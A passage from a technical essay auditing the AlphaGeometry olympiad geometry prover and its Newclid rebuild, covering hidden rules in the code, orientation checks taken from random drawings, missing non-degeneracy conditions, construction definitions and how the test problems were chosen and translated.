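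The eighth bookkeeping rule, r28, concludes that A, B and C are collinear if AB is parallel to AC. AR can derive d(AB) = d(AC), but "collinear" is not an equation, so Newclid kept the rule. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that AlphaGeometry2 also dropped redundant rules. It discarded the explicit rules for angles and distances, such as those about perpendicular and parallel lines, because AR makes these deductions automatically.

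General mathematics can replace seven geometric rules, but the engine still needs geometric knowledge. Gaussian elimination contains no geometry, so the geometry lies entirely in what the rows and columns of the matrix stand for. Todd shows this with a single matrix of seven rows and eleven columns that proves two different theorems. In the first, a quadrilateral ABCD is inscribed in a circle, its diagonals meet at E, and F is the centre of the circle through A, D and E. The theorem states that EF is perpendicular to BC. The second theorem concerns the angle bisectors of an arbitrary quadrilateral.

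That interpretation of d(AB) as a direction already assumes the parallel postulate, though. The three full angles of triangle ABC, taken in order around it, are d(BC) − d(AB), d(CA) − d(BC) and d(AB) − d(CA). Their sum is 0 whatever the directions are, so the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees becomes 0 = 0. Euclid's proof of that theorem depends on the parallel postulate. In hyperbolic geometry, where the postulate fails, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, so it is impossible to assign directions to lines so that every angle is a difference of directions.

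The logarithms presuppose much less, only the arithmetic fact that ratios of lengths multiply and divide like other positive numbers. Newclid therefore replaced r10 and r31 with general algebra, but when it removed the five rules about angles, it relied on geometry already present in the encoding.

### Pythagoras's theorem and the limits of the encoding

The released engine could not use Pythagoras's theorem. If triangle ABC has its right angle at A, then AB² + AC² = BC². Taking logarithms gives log(AB² + AC²) = 2 log BC, but the left side does not simplify, because logarithms split products, not sums.

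No nontrivial linear equation in the logarithms of the side lengths holds for every right triangle. Suppose that α log AB + β log AC + γ log BC had the same value for every triangle with a right angle at A. If AC stays at length 1 while AB shrinks towards 0, log AB falls without limit, log AC stays at 0 and log BC approaches 0, so α must be 0. The same argument with AB and AC exchanged shows that β is 0. The remaining term, γ log BC, must then be constant, and since BC varies, γ is 0 too.

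The ingredients of a standard proof of the Pythagorean theorem all fit the engine's language or its tables. In a triangle with a right angle at A, let F be the foot of the altitude from A to BC. Similar triangles give AB² = BF · BC and AC² = CF · BC, which are linear in the logarithms of the lengths. BF + FC = BC is linear in the positions of the points. The theorem follows from adding the two products, but that requires multiplication and addition in the same equation, and the engine has no predicate for the result.

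The engine also could not handle questions about numerical values. AR could easily find the third angle of a triangle from the other two, but users could not pose this as a problem because the predicate for a constant angle did not work as a goal. The engine had no predicate for a constant length. Sicca and colleagues point out that the original logic did not depend on scale, so every derived fact was equally true of an enlarged copy of the figure. A length of 5 therefore has no meaning in that logic without a chosen unit.

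Sicca and colleagues argue that a program which solves olympiad problems without Pythagoras's theorem "overfits" to olympiad geometry, since every human contestant knows the theorem. This is a fair description of the engine's narrowness, but it is less relevant to the test score, because olympiad problems usually ask for relations between points and seldom give lengths as numbers. Newclid solved one of the five test problems that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve, using auxiliary points that people added. Sicca and colleagues credit this to two new rules about circles.

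Newclid introduced a predicate for constant lengths and assumed that all lengths in a problem use the same unnamed unit. Its first version of Pythagoras's theorem, r57, bypasses the linear equations and, according to the documentation, "does not solve the algebra". If the engine has derived a right angle and the lengths of two sides, special code calculates the third side and adds its length as a fact, so sides of 3 and 4 around a right angle give 5. If the engine has derived all three lengths and they satisfy the formula, the code adds the right angle. The rule works only in figures with numerical lengths.

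The same rebuild merged the table of lengths into the table of logarithms. Sicca and colleagues report no harm from this, because the old table held only simple equalities. But logarithms cannot express AB + BC = AC, and version 3.0 later added a rule, r83, that passes this equation to AR when B lies between A and C.

Version 3.0 also replaced r57 with two rules, r85 and r86, that together state a more general theorem. AB is perpendicular to CD exactly when AC² + BD² = AD² + BC². If A and C are the same point, this is Pythagoras's theorem. The equation is linear in the squares of the lengths. *Aristotle* (2025), which describes a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, reports that the prover's geometry engine, Yuclid, has a new AR table of squared lengths for such equations.

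With squared lengths as the unknowns, the theorem about altitudes can be proved without D, E or any circle, whereas the original engine needed auxiliary points from the language model. BH ⊥ AC gives AB² + CH² = BC² + AH², and CH ⊥ AB gives AC² + BH² = BC² + AH². Subtracting these equations gives AB² + CH² = AC² + BH², which by r86 means that AH is perpendicular to BC.

Yuclid can also add the sines of angles to its table of ratios, along with the law of sines. According to *Aristotle*, this lets the engine prove one more of the 30 test problems without auxiliary points, but makes it about ten times slower, so the recommended configuration leaves it off. Ptolemy's theorem states that AC · BD = AB · CD + BC · AD for a quadrilateral ABCD inscribed in a circle. Newclid's current list of predicates includes one that can express such an equation, but none of the three tables can hold it as a row,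 because it adds products of different lengths and is not linear in lengths, logarithms or squares.

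## Finding the rules and checks hidden in the program code

Some steps in an AlphaGeometry proof come from the program code rather than from the rule file or the tables of equations. Sicca and colleagues reorganised this code, about 16,000 highly entangled lines, when they built Newclid.

AlphaGeometry's code contains design decisions that the paper leaves out, and some of them affect which facts the engine can derive. Trinh and colleagues write that DD and AR need no design choices, but they also call the engine "an intricate integration" of the two and describe decisions about how to store facts and shorten proofs.

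### Inferences outside the rule file

Besides applying rules from the file and solving equations in AR, the engine can derive new facts using intrinsic rules in its code. These rules mostly cover steps that people take without noticing. For example, if E lies on the line AB, then AE is another name for that line. Some of the rules also save running time.

Some of the steps made in the code are larger than this. Rule r34 can establish that two triangles are similar, but none of the 43 rules in the file has "similar triangles" among its premises, so no rule then concludes that their angles are equal and their sides proportional. The altitude proof that comes with the released code needs that conclusion to get from similar triangles to EB:EC = EA:ED, so the code must supply it. Newclid later made this step explicit as rules r52 and r53. It also added explicit rules for two properties of a midpoint,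 which the original program had handled inside the definition of "midpoint".

Newclid labels intrinsic rules when it prints a proof, so its proof for the first problem of the 2008 olympiad shows how common they are. Only one of the first eight steps uses a rule from the file, as do about a quarter of the first hundred. The other steps apply intrinsic rules, use algebra, or look up facts the engine has already stored. The table gives five of the labels.

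| Label | Step in the proof | Geometry behind it |
|---|---|---|
| i00 | C₁C₂ ⊥ FO, DE ⊥ HO₂ and C₁C₂ ∥ DE, so FO ∥ HO₂ | Lines perpendicular to parallel lines are parallel |
| i01 | EB₁, EB₂ and EO₁ all equal EH, so B₁, B₂, O₁ and H lie on a circle | Points equally far from a centre lie on a circle |
| i04 | B₁ and B₂ both lie on the line AC, so A, B₁ and B₂ are collinear | Two points determine a line |
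| i05 | FE ∥ BC and A₁ lies on BC, so EF ∥ A₁B | A line keeps its direction under a new name |
| i11 | Two circles share B₁, B₂ and O₂, so all five of their points lie on one circle | Three points determine a circle |

The code and the file overlap. Label i01 has the same content as rule r01, and i00 is a slight extension of r00.

### How the graph merges lines and circles

Steps such as i04 and i11 follow from how the engine stores facts. The original program kept a graph of points, segments, directions, angles, ratios and circles, together with their numerical values. When the engine finds that two of these objects are the same, it merges them, and any fact stored about either one then applies to both.

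Suppose the engine has recorded that A, B and C are collinear and that A, B and D are collinear. Both lines pass through A and B, so the program merges them into one line with four points. The graph now contains "A, C and D are collinear", although no written rule derived it. A line with six points stands for 20 collinear triples, and a circle with six points stands for 15 sets of four points on a circle, so one merge can add many facts.

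Merging lines relies on the theorem that only one line passes through two distinct points, which is an axiom in Hilbert's system. Merging circles relies on the theorem that only one circle passes through three non-collinear points. Neither theorem is in the rule file. Sicca and colleagues stress that the engine records a point as lying on a line or circle only after deriving that fact, and that agreement in the drawn figure is not enough.

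A merged line no longer shows which facts put its points there, and traceback requires those facts. Trinh and colleagues therefore keep a second record, in which each derived collinearity is a link between three points. To justify "A, C and D are collinear", the program searches for the set of links that connects those points and gives the shortest justification. This problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The program uses a greedy method, which takes the link that looks best at each stage and can miss the shortest justification. The choice of method can therefore affect which premises appear in a proof.

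Even the order of a rule's premises is a design choice. Sicca and colleagues moved the premises with the fewest points to the front so that unsuccessful matches would fail sooner, which cut the running time on the 30 test problems by a little over 10%.

### The drawing behind the proof

When the engine reads a problem, it gives every point numerical coordinates, choosing at random wherever the constructions leave some freedom. It then checks whether the goal is true in the resulting drawing. If it is false, the engine discards the coordinates and draws again. The original program would repeat this forever for a goal that is never true, while Newclid stops after 10,000 attempts.

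Redrawing can also enforce a condition that the engine's language cannot express, such as "D lies inside the triangle", as long as random drawings satisfy it often enough. If one drawing in a thousand satisfies it, only about one run in 22,000 will use up all 10,000 attempts without finding such a drawing.

The engine keeps using the drawing during the proof. Many rules have a premise such as `ncoll` or `sameside` (which concerns the order of points on a line). No rule has either of these as its conclusion, so the engine can't derive them and has to check them in the drawing. The rule file at least lists these conditions, but the original file had no premise for a triangle's *orientation*, meaning whether its corners run clockwise or anticlockwise.

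Orientation matters because a full angle does not distinguish the two directions along a line. Rule r33, for example, is the criterion that two sides and the angle between them determine a triangle. Suppose triangles ABC and PQR have B and Q at (0, 0) and C and R at (2, 0). A is at distance 1 from B, in the direction 60 degrees above BC, and P is at distance 1 from B in the opposite direction. Then AB = PQ and BC = QR, and the full angles at B and Q are equal because P lies on line AB. But AC is √3 (about 1.73) and PR is √7 (about 2.65), so the triangles are not congruent.

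Read literally, then, r33 is false for full angles. It works in the program because the function that matches it to a figure also compares the orientations of the two triangles, which here are opposite. According to Newclid's documentation, at least seven of the nine triangle rules originally relied on a check of this kind. The check did not appear in the printed proofs, and some of the rules indicated it only with an asterisk, as in `simtri*` for similar triangles. Siddhartha Gadgil, who had been reading the source code, asked in van Doorn's thread what the asterisk meant, but nobody there explained it. Newclid's documentation now explains that the asterisk marks rules for which the program tests both orientations.

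Random coordinates can reverse a triangle about half the time. Sicca and colleagues ran the engine repeatedly on the same problems, without the language model, and the proofs changed from run to run. They traced this to the coordinates, which seemed to be the only source of randomness. So DD and AR are deterministic once the program has drawn the figure, but the problem's premises alone do not determine the proof.

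### Problem 2 of the 2009 olympiad

In one published proof, the random choice affects whether the argument is correct. Problem 2 of the 2009 olympiad starts with a triangle ABC and the centre O of the circle through its corners. P and Q are points on the sides CA and AB, and K, L and M are the midpoints of BP, CQ and PQ. The line PQ is tangent to the circle through K, L and M. The task is to prove that OP = OQ.

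AlphaGeometry's proof introduces an auxiliary point D where two circles meet. They meet in two points, and the proof does not specify which of them is D. The program chose one at random when it assigned the coordinates. Sicca and colleagues checked what happens with the other point and found that two steps fail:

- Step 11 states that ∠MLK = ∠DML, which is then false for full angles.
- Step 15 states that the angle between LD and CO equals ∠QBO, which is then false under any definition of an angle.

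The two points where two circles meet are mirror images in the line through the centres. Choosing the other point as D reverses the orientation of the triangle formed by D and the centres, so an orientation check can give a different result. Both choices give the engine the same starting facts, and only the coordinates differ. Using Newclid to control the orientations, Sicca and colleagues found that the engine could not have completed the proof from the language model's suggestion if the random choice had picked the other point.

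This does not cast doubt on the theorem or the proof's general approach. D is an auxiliary point, so the writer of the proof can choose either intersection, and a person could repair the text by specifying which one. They would also have to show that this point has the required orientation in every triangle the problem allows, whereas AlphaGeometry checked only one drawing.

### Missing conditions in three rules

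A *non-degeneracy condition* excludes cases in which a figure collapses, such as a triangle whose corners all lie on one line. According to Newclid's documentation, the original versions of r07, r26 and r42 each lacked such a condition.

Rule r26 is about the diagonals of a parallelogram. In its original form, it states that if M is the midpoint of AB, AC is parallel to BD, and AD is parallel to BC, then M is also the midpoint of CD. This can fail when all the points lie on one line, for example with A at 0, M at 1, B at 2, C at 5 and D at 6. M is the midpoint of AB, and AC, BD, AD and BC are all the same line, which the engine counts as parallel to itself, as rule r28 requires. The premises therefore hold, but the midpoint of CD is at 5.5. Newclid excludes this case with the extra premise that A, B and D are not collinear. Rules r07 and r42, which concern parallel lines that cut two other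 lines in proportion, fail in the same way when everything lies on one line.

In van Doorn's thread, Julien Narboux raised a similar problem with r06, the rule about the midpoints of two sides of a triangle. The rule should require B and C to be different points, because otherwise there is no line BC. Newclid's version of r06 still lacks this premise, but the program does not create two points in the same place, so the condition holds.

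Joseph Myers wrote in the same thread that proving such conditions was most of his work when he translated an olympiad geometry problem into Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only after a small core program, the kernel, has verified every step. Myers found no such intermediate results in AlphaGeometry's published proofs and did not know how the program managed without them. Most of the answer is in the rebuilt code, where the program takes these conditions from the drawing. Human contestants sometimes have to prove them. According to Myers, some contestants could have lost points on Problem 6 of the 2023 olympiad for failing to prove that six points do not lie on one circle.

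### What the numerical checks can catch

A system of rules is *sound* if every fact it derives is true in every figure that satisfies the premises. The examples for r26 and r33 show that the original rule file is not sound on its own, but AlphaGeometry never used it that way. Trinh and colleagues write that in geometry environments of this type "each proof step is logically and numerically verified". In the r26 example, such a check would compare the supposed midpoint at 1 with the real one at 5.5 and reject the step.

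Checking statements numerically in a randomly drawn figure is a strong defence against false equalities, because two lengths or angles that are not equal in general will almost never agree to many decimal places. The check is much weaker against a statement that is true in half of all possible figures, because the random figure will often be one of those. The proof for the 2009 problem passed because every step was true in the figure the program had drawn. The initial test of the goal adds to this weakness, because the engine only works with drawings in which the goal is true.

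Mirek Olšák, who wrote GeoLogic, made a similar distinction in van Doorn's thread. To his knowledge, AlphaGeometry relies on the numerical model for topological statements, such as which side of a line a point is on, so its proofs do not translate directly into formal mathematics. *LeanGeo* (2025), which presents a Lean library for competition geometry, also warns that relying on graphical verification can lead to unsoundness.

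The inscribed-angle rule r03 can fail for ordinary angles on opposite sides of a chord, but the engine uses full angles, as Newclid's guide to its predicates confirms, so r03 is correct for any four distinct points on a circle. *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation* (2025), in *Lean*'s community forum, therefore goes too far when it gives r03 as an example of the "wrong rules", which it considers an even worse problem than the orientation checks. Its objection to the orientation checks is better founded, although the 2009 problem supports it only as a criticism of what the printed proof leaves out.

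People had already proved all the theorems used as test problems, so these gaps do not put the theorems in doubt, but they make a printed proof harder to trust without checking it. The output needs checking because it can include a claim that no earlier step establishes, such as the collinearity that reduced AlphaGeometry's score from 25 to 24.

The synthetic training proofs presumably have the same gaps, because the same engine produced them from drawn figures. These gaps probably matter less for the language model, which only proposes points. The engine then checks each proposal on the new problem, using that problem's own drawing.

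### How an auditor can find hidden knowledge

AlphaGeometry's printed proofs were a poor guide to its code because they did not state which rule justified each step. Sicca and colleagues therefore rebuilt the *dependency graph*, which records every derived fact with its premises and the rule or function that produced it. The graph showed connections that were missing from the proofs. For example, it showed that the construction for an angle of a given size used a partly working predicate for constant angles.

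Small test problems are also useful. Sicca and colleagues used them to find the missing link between midpoints and the ratio 1:2, and also found that the engine lacked rules for some basic properties of circles. They also built an interface that lets a person apply a single theorem and see its effect, which is much more precise than examining a complete run. Newclid accepts a separate rule file for each problem, so an auditor can also remove rules. If the engine still proves something with an empty file, the knowledge must come from the constructions, the algebra or the code.

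Newclid lets the user fix the *seed*, the number that determines all the random choices, so that a run can be repeated. Changing only the seed then shows whether a different drawing leads to a different proof. Newclid also turned the hidden orientation check into an explicit predicate, `sameclock`, so readers can now see where a proof uses orientation. A user can add an orientation as an extra goal, which makes the program redraw the figure until it has that orientation. Sicca and colleagues tested both versions of D this way.

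Moving to a different engine can also expose hidden rules. When Newclid's developers connected Newclid to Yuclid, Harmonic's engine, they had to add rule r82, which states that if A, B and C are collinear, then AB is parallel to BC. Newclid's own engine derives this automatically, so nobody had needed to write it down before.

### Checking the rules in a proof assistant

A formal proof of each rule would show which conditions it needs. Bordg (2026), in *The Topological Dual of a Dataset*, takes a step in this direction by encoding the logic that AlphaGeometry's rules use in Lean. Bordg points out that the symbolic engine has no formal proof of soundness. In the Lean version, each fact in the deduction closure has a proof tree showing how it follows from the premises and the rules.

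The rules themselves remain unproved at first. Bordg proposes to postulate them with `sorry`, a Lean command that accepts a statement without proof, and to replace these placeholders with real proofs later. What Lean has verified is a soundness theorem for the logic:

T ⊢ σ ⟹ (M ⊨ T ⟹ M ⊨ σ)

Here T is a set of rules, σ is a statement, and M is a mathematical structure such as the Euclidean plane. By the theorem, if σ follows from the rules and all the rules are true in M, then σ is true in M. The second condition matters for AlphaGeometry because if T includes r26 in its original form, the rules are not all true in the Euclidean plane, so the theorem does not guarantee that facts derived from them are true there.

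Proofs of all 43 rules would not cover the intrinsic rules or the facts that the engine reads from the drawing. *Euclean* (2026), which presents a system for translating geometry problems into Lean, illustrates how much a formal version must state. In its example, obtaining a point where two circles meet requires both radii to be positive and the distance between the centres to be less than the sum of the radii and greater than their difference. AlphaGeometry relies instead on a drawing in which the circles meet. A formal version of the 2009 proof would need all these conditions for D, plus another to select one of the two points.

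Another approach avoids AlphaGeometry's rules altogether. *MechGeo* (2026) reports Lean proofs of 44 olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2026. Its prover uses theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and turns some steps into algebra. External algebra programs can help find those steps, but Lean's kernel checks the complete proof, so the result doesn't depend on an unproved list of geometry rules or on a drawing.

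## Examining the construction vocabulary and the translated problems

The engine receives test problems, random training figures and auxiliary points through the same vocabulary of constructions. Proving all the deduction rules in Lean would not check this vocabulary, because those proofs would assume the premises that the constructions supply.

### What a construction contains

The original constructions are in `defs.txt`, the second of the two text files the engine needs. Newclid's *JGEX definitions* documents more than 60 of them. A typical one is `foot x a b c`, which drops a perpendicular from A to the line BC. It requires that A, B and C do not lie on one line. It creates a new point, X, and adds the facts that X lies on BC and that AX is perpendicular to BC. A numerical recipe calculates where X goes in the drawing. The recipe is program code, so anyone who adds a construction has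 to write a drawing function as well as a line of text.

The simplest constructions assert few or no facts. `free` creates a point with random coordinates and asserts nothing about it. `on_line x a b` asserts only that X is collinear with A and B. Its recipe returns the whole line, and the program picks a random point on it. Two constructions of this kind can define the same point. For example, `x = on_line x a b, on_circle x o c` puts X where the line AB meets the circle with centre O through C, and asserts one fact for each condition.

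Composite constructions do several steps at once. `incenter2` takes a triangle, creates its incentre and the three points where the inscribed circle touches the sides, and asserts eleven facts. `ninepoints` creates the midpoints of the three sides and the centre of the circle through them.

### Theorems that come free

Some constructions assert more than is needed to define their points. The extra facts are theorems, and the engine receives them as premises.

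| Construction | Enough to define it | Also asserted | Theorem behind the extra fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isosceles triangle ABC | AB = AC | ∠ABC = ∠BCA | The base angles are equal |
| Orthocentre H | HA ⊥ BC, HB ⊥ AC | HC ⊥ AB | The three altitudes meet in one point |
| Incentre I | IA and IB bisect the angles at A and B | IC bisects the angle at C | The three bisectors meet in one point |
| Centroid G | G lies on two medians | G lies on the third | The three medians meet in one point |
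| Parallelogram ABCX | AB ∥ CX, AX ∥ BC | AB = CX, AX = BC | Opposite sides are equal |
| Rectangle ABCD | Opposite sides parallel, one right angle | AC = BD, among others | The diagonals are equal |

The altitude problem in the released code defines the orthocentre by two perpendiculars. If it used the `orthocenter` construction instead, the goal would be one of the premises, so there would be nothing to prove.

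This is fair in a competition, where contestants may also cite the theorem. But it means that theorems people proved long ago enter the engine through the construction file as well as the rules, and an auditor who reads only `rules.txt` would miss those in the construction file.

Whoever writes a construction decides which facts it asserts. `ninepoints` is named after the theorem that the midpoints of a triangle's sides and the feet of its altitudes lie on one circle, but it asserts nothing about the feet. According to Newclid, the original `midpoint` did not assert the predicate "midpoint", so the engine had to recover that fact during the proof.

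### Why uniform sampling favours familiar figures

The sampler chooses uniformly at random from the list of actions, but people chose which actions to include. For example, the original list has an action for dividing a segment into three equal parts but none for dividing it in the ratio 2:5.

A rough calculation shows how much a composite action matters. Suppose a simplified sampler starts with a triangle, chooses each action from a list of 50 with equal probability, and chooses the action's points at random. To build the figure of `ninepoints` from basic actions, it has to choose "midpoint" three times and then "centre of the circle through three points". The probability of choosing those four actions in that order is 1 in 50⁴, or 1 in 6.25 million.

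It also has to choose the right points. The first midpoint is always on a side, the second is on a new side in 2 of 6 cases, and the third in 1 of 10. The figure then has six points, which form 17 triangles, and only one of these has the three midpoints as its vertices. Together these choices reduce the probability by another factor of 510, to about 1 in 3.2 billion. With `ninepoints` in the list, the same figure has a probability of 1 in 50.

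In a billion samples, the basic route would be expected to appear as the first four steps less than once, while the composite action would come first about 20 million times. Longer samples give the basic route more chances to appear, so the gap in the real data must be smaller, but it would still be large.

The choice of starting triangle has a similar effect. In a list that Crisostomo reproduces from the AlphaGeometry paper, six actions create a triangle from nothing. One creates a general triangle, and the others create an isosceles triangle, a right triangle, an isosceles right triangle, an equilateral triangle, and a triangle with two sides in the ratio 1:2. Three points placed at random would almost never form any of these five special triangles.

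Trinh and colleagues report that their generator rediscovered some fairly complex theorems from the literature. They attribute this to composite actions such as "taking centroid" and "taking excentre", which by chance sampled the premises of well-known theorems. Newclid's *Frequently Asked Questions* shows how long such premises can be without composite actions. Its version of the nine-point circle theorem constructs three midpoints and three feet one by one, and the goal is to prove that all six points lie on a circle. With the composite action `ninepoints`, adding a single `foot` completes the premises for proving that one of the feet lies on the circle.

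Trinh and colleagues found that most synthetic premises lack the symmetry of theorems that people discover, presumably because a few random additions soon spoil any symmetry in the starting figure. The human list of constructions made familiar configurations common in the data, but the random steps added much that nobody had studied.

### Two constructions made for single problems

Alongside constructions such as "midpoint" and "incentre", the original release includes `e5128` and `3peq`, which Newclid describes as each created specifically for one problem in JGEX-AG-231. This is the judgement of Newclid's developers, who did not write the original file, but the name `e5128` supports it because the corresponding problem is labelled E051-28.

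`3peq` takes a triangle ABC and creates X on line AB, Y on line AC and Z on line BC, so that Z is the midpoint of XY. Basic actions can produce the same figure in another order, by starting with triangle AXY, taking the midpoint Z of XY, choosing B on AX, and letting BZ meet AY at C. With `3peq`, a translator can keep the original order and start from ABC.

A stranger construction, `e5128`, takes points A, B, C and D with BC = CD and BC perpendicular to BA, so the line AB touches the circle with centre C through B and D. It draws Y at the midpoint of AB and X where the line DY meets the circle again. It asserts ∠(AB, AD) = ∠(XA, XY), but not YA = YB.

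The two conditions are equivalent. Because AB is a tangent, YB² = YX · YD. The equal angles make triangles YAX and YDA similar, so YA² = YX · YD. Therefore YA = YB, and Y is the midpoint. Whoever wrote the recipe used the midpoint to draw the figure but gave the engine only the angles, so the midpoint can still be something to prove. A person had to supply the midpoint for the drawing because a program that places points one at a time would struggle to find Y from the angles alone.

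The presence of these constructions in the release shows only that people needed them to state test problems. Whether they influenced the training data depends on the sampler. Trinh and colleagues say their paper gives the full list of sampling actions. The version that Crisostomo credits to the paper has 54 entries, including `3peq` but not `e5128`, and a note that other constructions exist.

On this evidence, the sampler could use `3peq`, and nothing indicates that it used `e5128`. If Newclid's account of the origin of `3peq` is right, this action is an exception to the paper's statement that the sampling used no premises from human-designed problems. The sampler did not read the test problem, but it had an action that produces that problem's figure in one step, and it was as likely to choose that action as "midpoint". The exception is small, since it concerns one action of 54 and one problem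 of 231, and Newclid does not connect it with any of the olympiad problems in IMO-AG-30.

### Choosing the test problems

Trinh and colleagues built IMO-AG-30 using olympiad geometry problems from 2000 onwards. They kept the problems that AlphaGeometry's language could represent, which were 75% of the non-combinatorial ones, and excluded others, including geometric inequalities. A score on this set therefore does not measure performance on the other quarter, part of which AlphaGeometry2's wider language later covered.

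The set's 30 entries come from fewer than 30 original problems, because the original program could not handle several goals in one problem and the translators split those that had them. Sicca and colleagues count 27 original problems, three of them split in two. In Newclid's *imo_ag_30*, which lists all the entries by name, only Problem 2 of 2002 and Problem 1 of 2008 appear twice, which gives 28 originals. Counted by original problem, 25 solved entries out of 30 become 23 complete solutions out of 28, so the splitting hardly changes the result.

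The vocabulary has a construction for the incentre of a triangle but no predicate for it. The goal of the 2002 problem is to prove that a certain point is the incentre of a triangle, so a translator has to replace that goal with separate equalities of angles.

Newclid also names three problems that seem to fit the language but are missing from the set: Problem 1 of 2005, Problem 2 of 2007 and Problem 3 of 2013. It suggests that they may be *overdetermined*, meaning that some point has to satisfy more conditions than the program can use to place it. The 2005 problem puts six points on the sides of an equilateral triangle to form a hexagon with equal sides. Whichever point comes last has to lie on a given side and be the right distance from each of its two neighbours, which makes three conditions when two are enough to fix a point.

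JGEX-AG-231 comes instead from the JGEX problem collection. *Using JGEX as guide . . . for math contests* (Ganglmayr and Kovács, 2023) describes the use of JGEX in Austrian schools, especially for competition tasks.

The problems in the set vary in difficulty. Duan and colleagues call them relatively simple, and Newclid's *JGEX problems datasets* calls them simpler. Trinh and colleagues point out that some, such as Morley's theorem, are harder than typical olympiad problems. In Morley's theorem, the lines that trisect a triangle's angles form an equilateral triangle.

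Sicca and colleagues regard the larger set as more representative, although they note that its collection procedure is undocumented. Its size makes the scores depend less on a few problems. But the problems were collected for a program with a similar language and method, so the set is a poor test of how AlphaGeometry would perform on geometry problems from other sources.

Later test sets can have the same bias. Newclid's developers chose the olympiad problems in *new_benchmark_50* solely by whether they could translate them into AlphaGeometry's original language. In *Position*, Genevaux and Frieder argue that gaps in the documentation of such languages can also bias a benchmark, since people may leave out problems that the software could have represented. Their collection of 78 problems keeps the original wording beside each translation so readers can compare the two.

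### What a translator adds

Translating a problem can change what the system still has to find. Crisostomo tested AlphaGeometry on an Italian olympiad problem that asks for a proof that two circles are tangent. The engine has no predicate for tangent circles, so he added the centres of both circles and asked for a proof that the centres and the circles' common point are collinear.

The translation is correct, but the original statement mentions neither centre. The official solution begins by introducing both, so the translator had already taken a step that a contestant would have to think of. The engine still needed an auxiliary point from the language model, so a good deal of the problem was left to solve.

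The same device appears in the translation of Problem 6 of the 2011 olympiad, one of the five that AlphaGeometry did not solve. The goal is again to prove that two circles touch, and the translation states this as the collinearity of their centres and a common point X. The published solution that Sicca and colleagues discuss defines another point K and proves that K and X are the same. AlphaGeometry cannot follow this proof because it cannot create two points in the same place and has no rule for concluding that two points are the same. Sicca and colleagues tried many auxiliary points without success, but found no clear reason why a different proof should be impossible.

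### External tangents in 2008

Problem 6 of the 2008 olympiad fails for a more basic reason. In a convex quadrilateral ABCD, circles are inscribed in triangles ABC and ADC. A third circle, ω, touches the extension of BA beyond A, the extension of BC beyond C, and the lines AD and CD. The task is to prove that the two common external tangents of the inscribed circles meet on ω.

An external tangent has both circles on the same side of it, and an internal tangent passes between them. Two separate circles have two of each. If their centres are at (0, 0) and (6, 0) and their radii are 2 and 1, the external tangents meet at (12, 0) and the internal ones at (4, 0).

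The construction `cc_tangent` draws the external pair of common tangents to two circles. It encodes the fact that each tangent touches both circles by making the radius to each point of contact perpendicular to the tangent. The same facts hold for the internal tangents, so the engine's list of facts does not identify which pair is intended in the problem.

The four tangents cross in six points, and only one of these lies on ω. The crossing point of the internal tangents does not, because it lies between the centres of the inscribed circles and so inside ABCD, while ω is entirely outside ABCD. Yet this point satisfies every fact that the translation supplies. A proof that used only those facts and valid rules would therefore also show that this point lies on ω, which is false. So no such proof exists, however many auxiliary points the language model adds.

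Sicca and colleagues conclude that the problem is undecidable for the engine. This is true for the listed facts, which could not justify the result on their own. But orientation checks like those behind the 2009 proof could in principle distinguish the tangents, so the argument does not quite rule out a successful run.

The translation contains a good deal of human work. It reverses the order of the problem, starting with ω and four points on it and then constructing A, B, C and D from the tangents at those points. It also fixes the coordinates of the four points, some of them to 16 decimal places, presumably so that the drawing shows the intended arrangement.

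### A point inside a triangle in 2021

Sicca and colleagues make the same argument about Problem 3 of 2021, in which a point D lies inside an acute triangle ABC, on the bisector of the angle at A. The other points are:

- E on the line AC, with ∠EDA = ∠DCB
- F on the line AB, with ∠FDA = ∠DBC
- X on the line AC, with XB = XC
- O₁ and O₂, the centres of the circles through A, D, C and through E, X, D

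The task is to prove that the lines BC, EF and O₁O₂ meet in one point. In the translation, Y is the intersection of EF and BC, and the goal is to prove that O₁, O₂ and Y are collinear.

The engine cannot express "D is inside the triangle". According to Sicca and colleagues, if D is outside, every listed fact still holds but the goal is false, so any proof from those facts would prove a false statement.

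Whether this is correct depends on the kind of angle. Take A = (0, 0), B = (4, 2), C = (2, −1) and D = (4, 0). D is on the bisector, which is the horizontal axis, but outside the triangle, because BC crosses the axis at x = 8/3. With full angles, the conditions give E = (32, −16), F = (16, 8) and X = (15, −7.5). EF and BC then meet at Y = (12, 14), and the centres are O₁ = (2, 1.5) and O₂ = (77, 95.25). The slope of O₁Y is 12.5/10 = 1.25 and the slope of O₁O₂ is 93.75/75 = 1.25, so the three points are collinear and the goal is true.

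With ordinary angles, the same D gives different points, E = (32/15, −16/15) and F = (16/7, 8/7), and the three points are no longer collinear. Contestants work with ordinary angles, so the competition problem has to include the word "inside". The engine does not need this condition because it works with full angles.

This holds beyond the one example. In any fixed triangle that meets the olympiad's conditions, D can move along the bisector at distance t from A. With full angles, the coordinates of all the other points are quotients of polynomials in t, so "O₁, O₂ and Y are collinear" amounts to a polynomial equation in t. By the olympiad theorem, the equation holds for the infinitely many values of t that put D inside the triangle. Only the zero polynomial has infinitely many roots, so the equation holds for every t at which the points exist.

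The translated statement is therefore true even without the word "inside", so the omission does not explain why AlphaGeometry failed. The engine may have lacked a necessary rule, or the language model may not have found the right auxiliary points. This reasoning does not apply to the 2008 problem, where the listed facts allow a figure in which the goal is false.

### The "more general" theorem of 2004

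The abstract of the AlphaGeometry paper reports that the program discovered a generalised version of "a translated IMO theorem in 2004".

Problem 1 of 2004 starts with an acute triangle ABC in which AB and AC differ. The circle with diameter BC meets AB again at M and AC again at N, and O is the midpoint of BC. The bisectors of the angles BAC and MON meet at R. The task is to prove that the circles through B, M, R and through C, N, R have a common point on the side BC. In the translation, P is the point other than R where these circles meet, and the goal is to prove that P, B and C are collinear.

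When Trinh and colleagues ran traceback on AlphaGeometry's proof, the premise that O is the midpoint of BC was missing from the steps. The translated theorem remains true without it. A short proof shows why:

1. O is the centre of a circle through M and N, so OM = ON. R lies on the bisector of the angle MON, so RM = RN.
2. R also lies on the bisector of the angle at A. A point on that bisector that is equally far from M and N lies on the circle through A, M and N, provided that AM and AN differ.
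3. By the inscribed-angle theorem on this circle, ∠(MA, MR) = ∠(NA, NR). On the circles through P, the same theorem gives ∠(PB, PR) = ∠(MB, MR) and ∠(PC, PR) = ∠(NC, NR).
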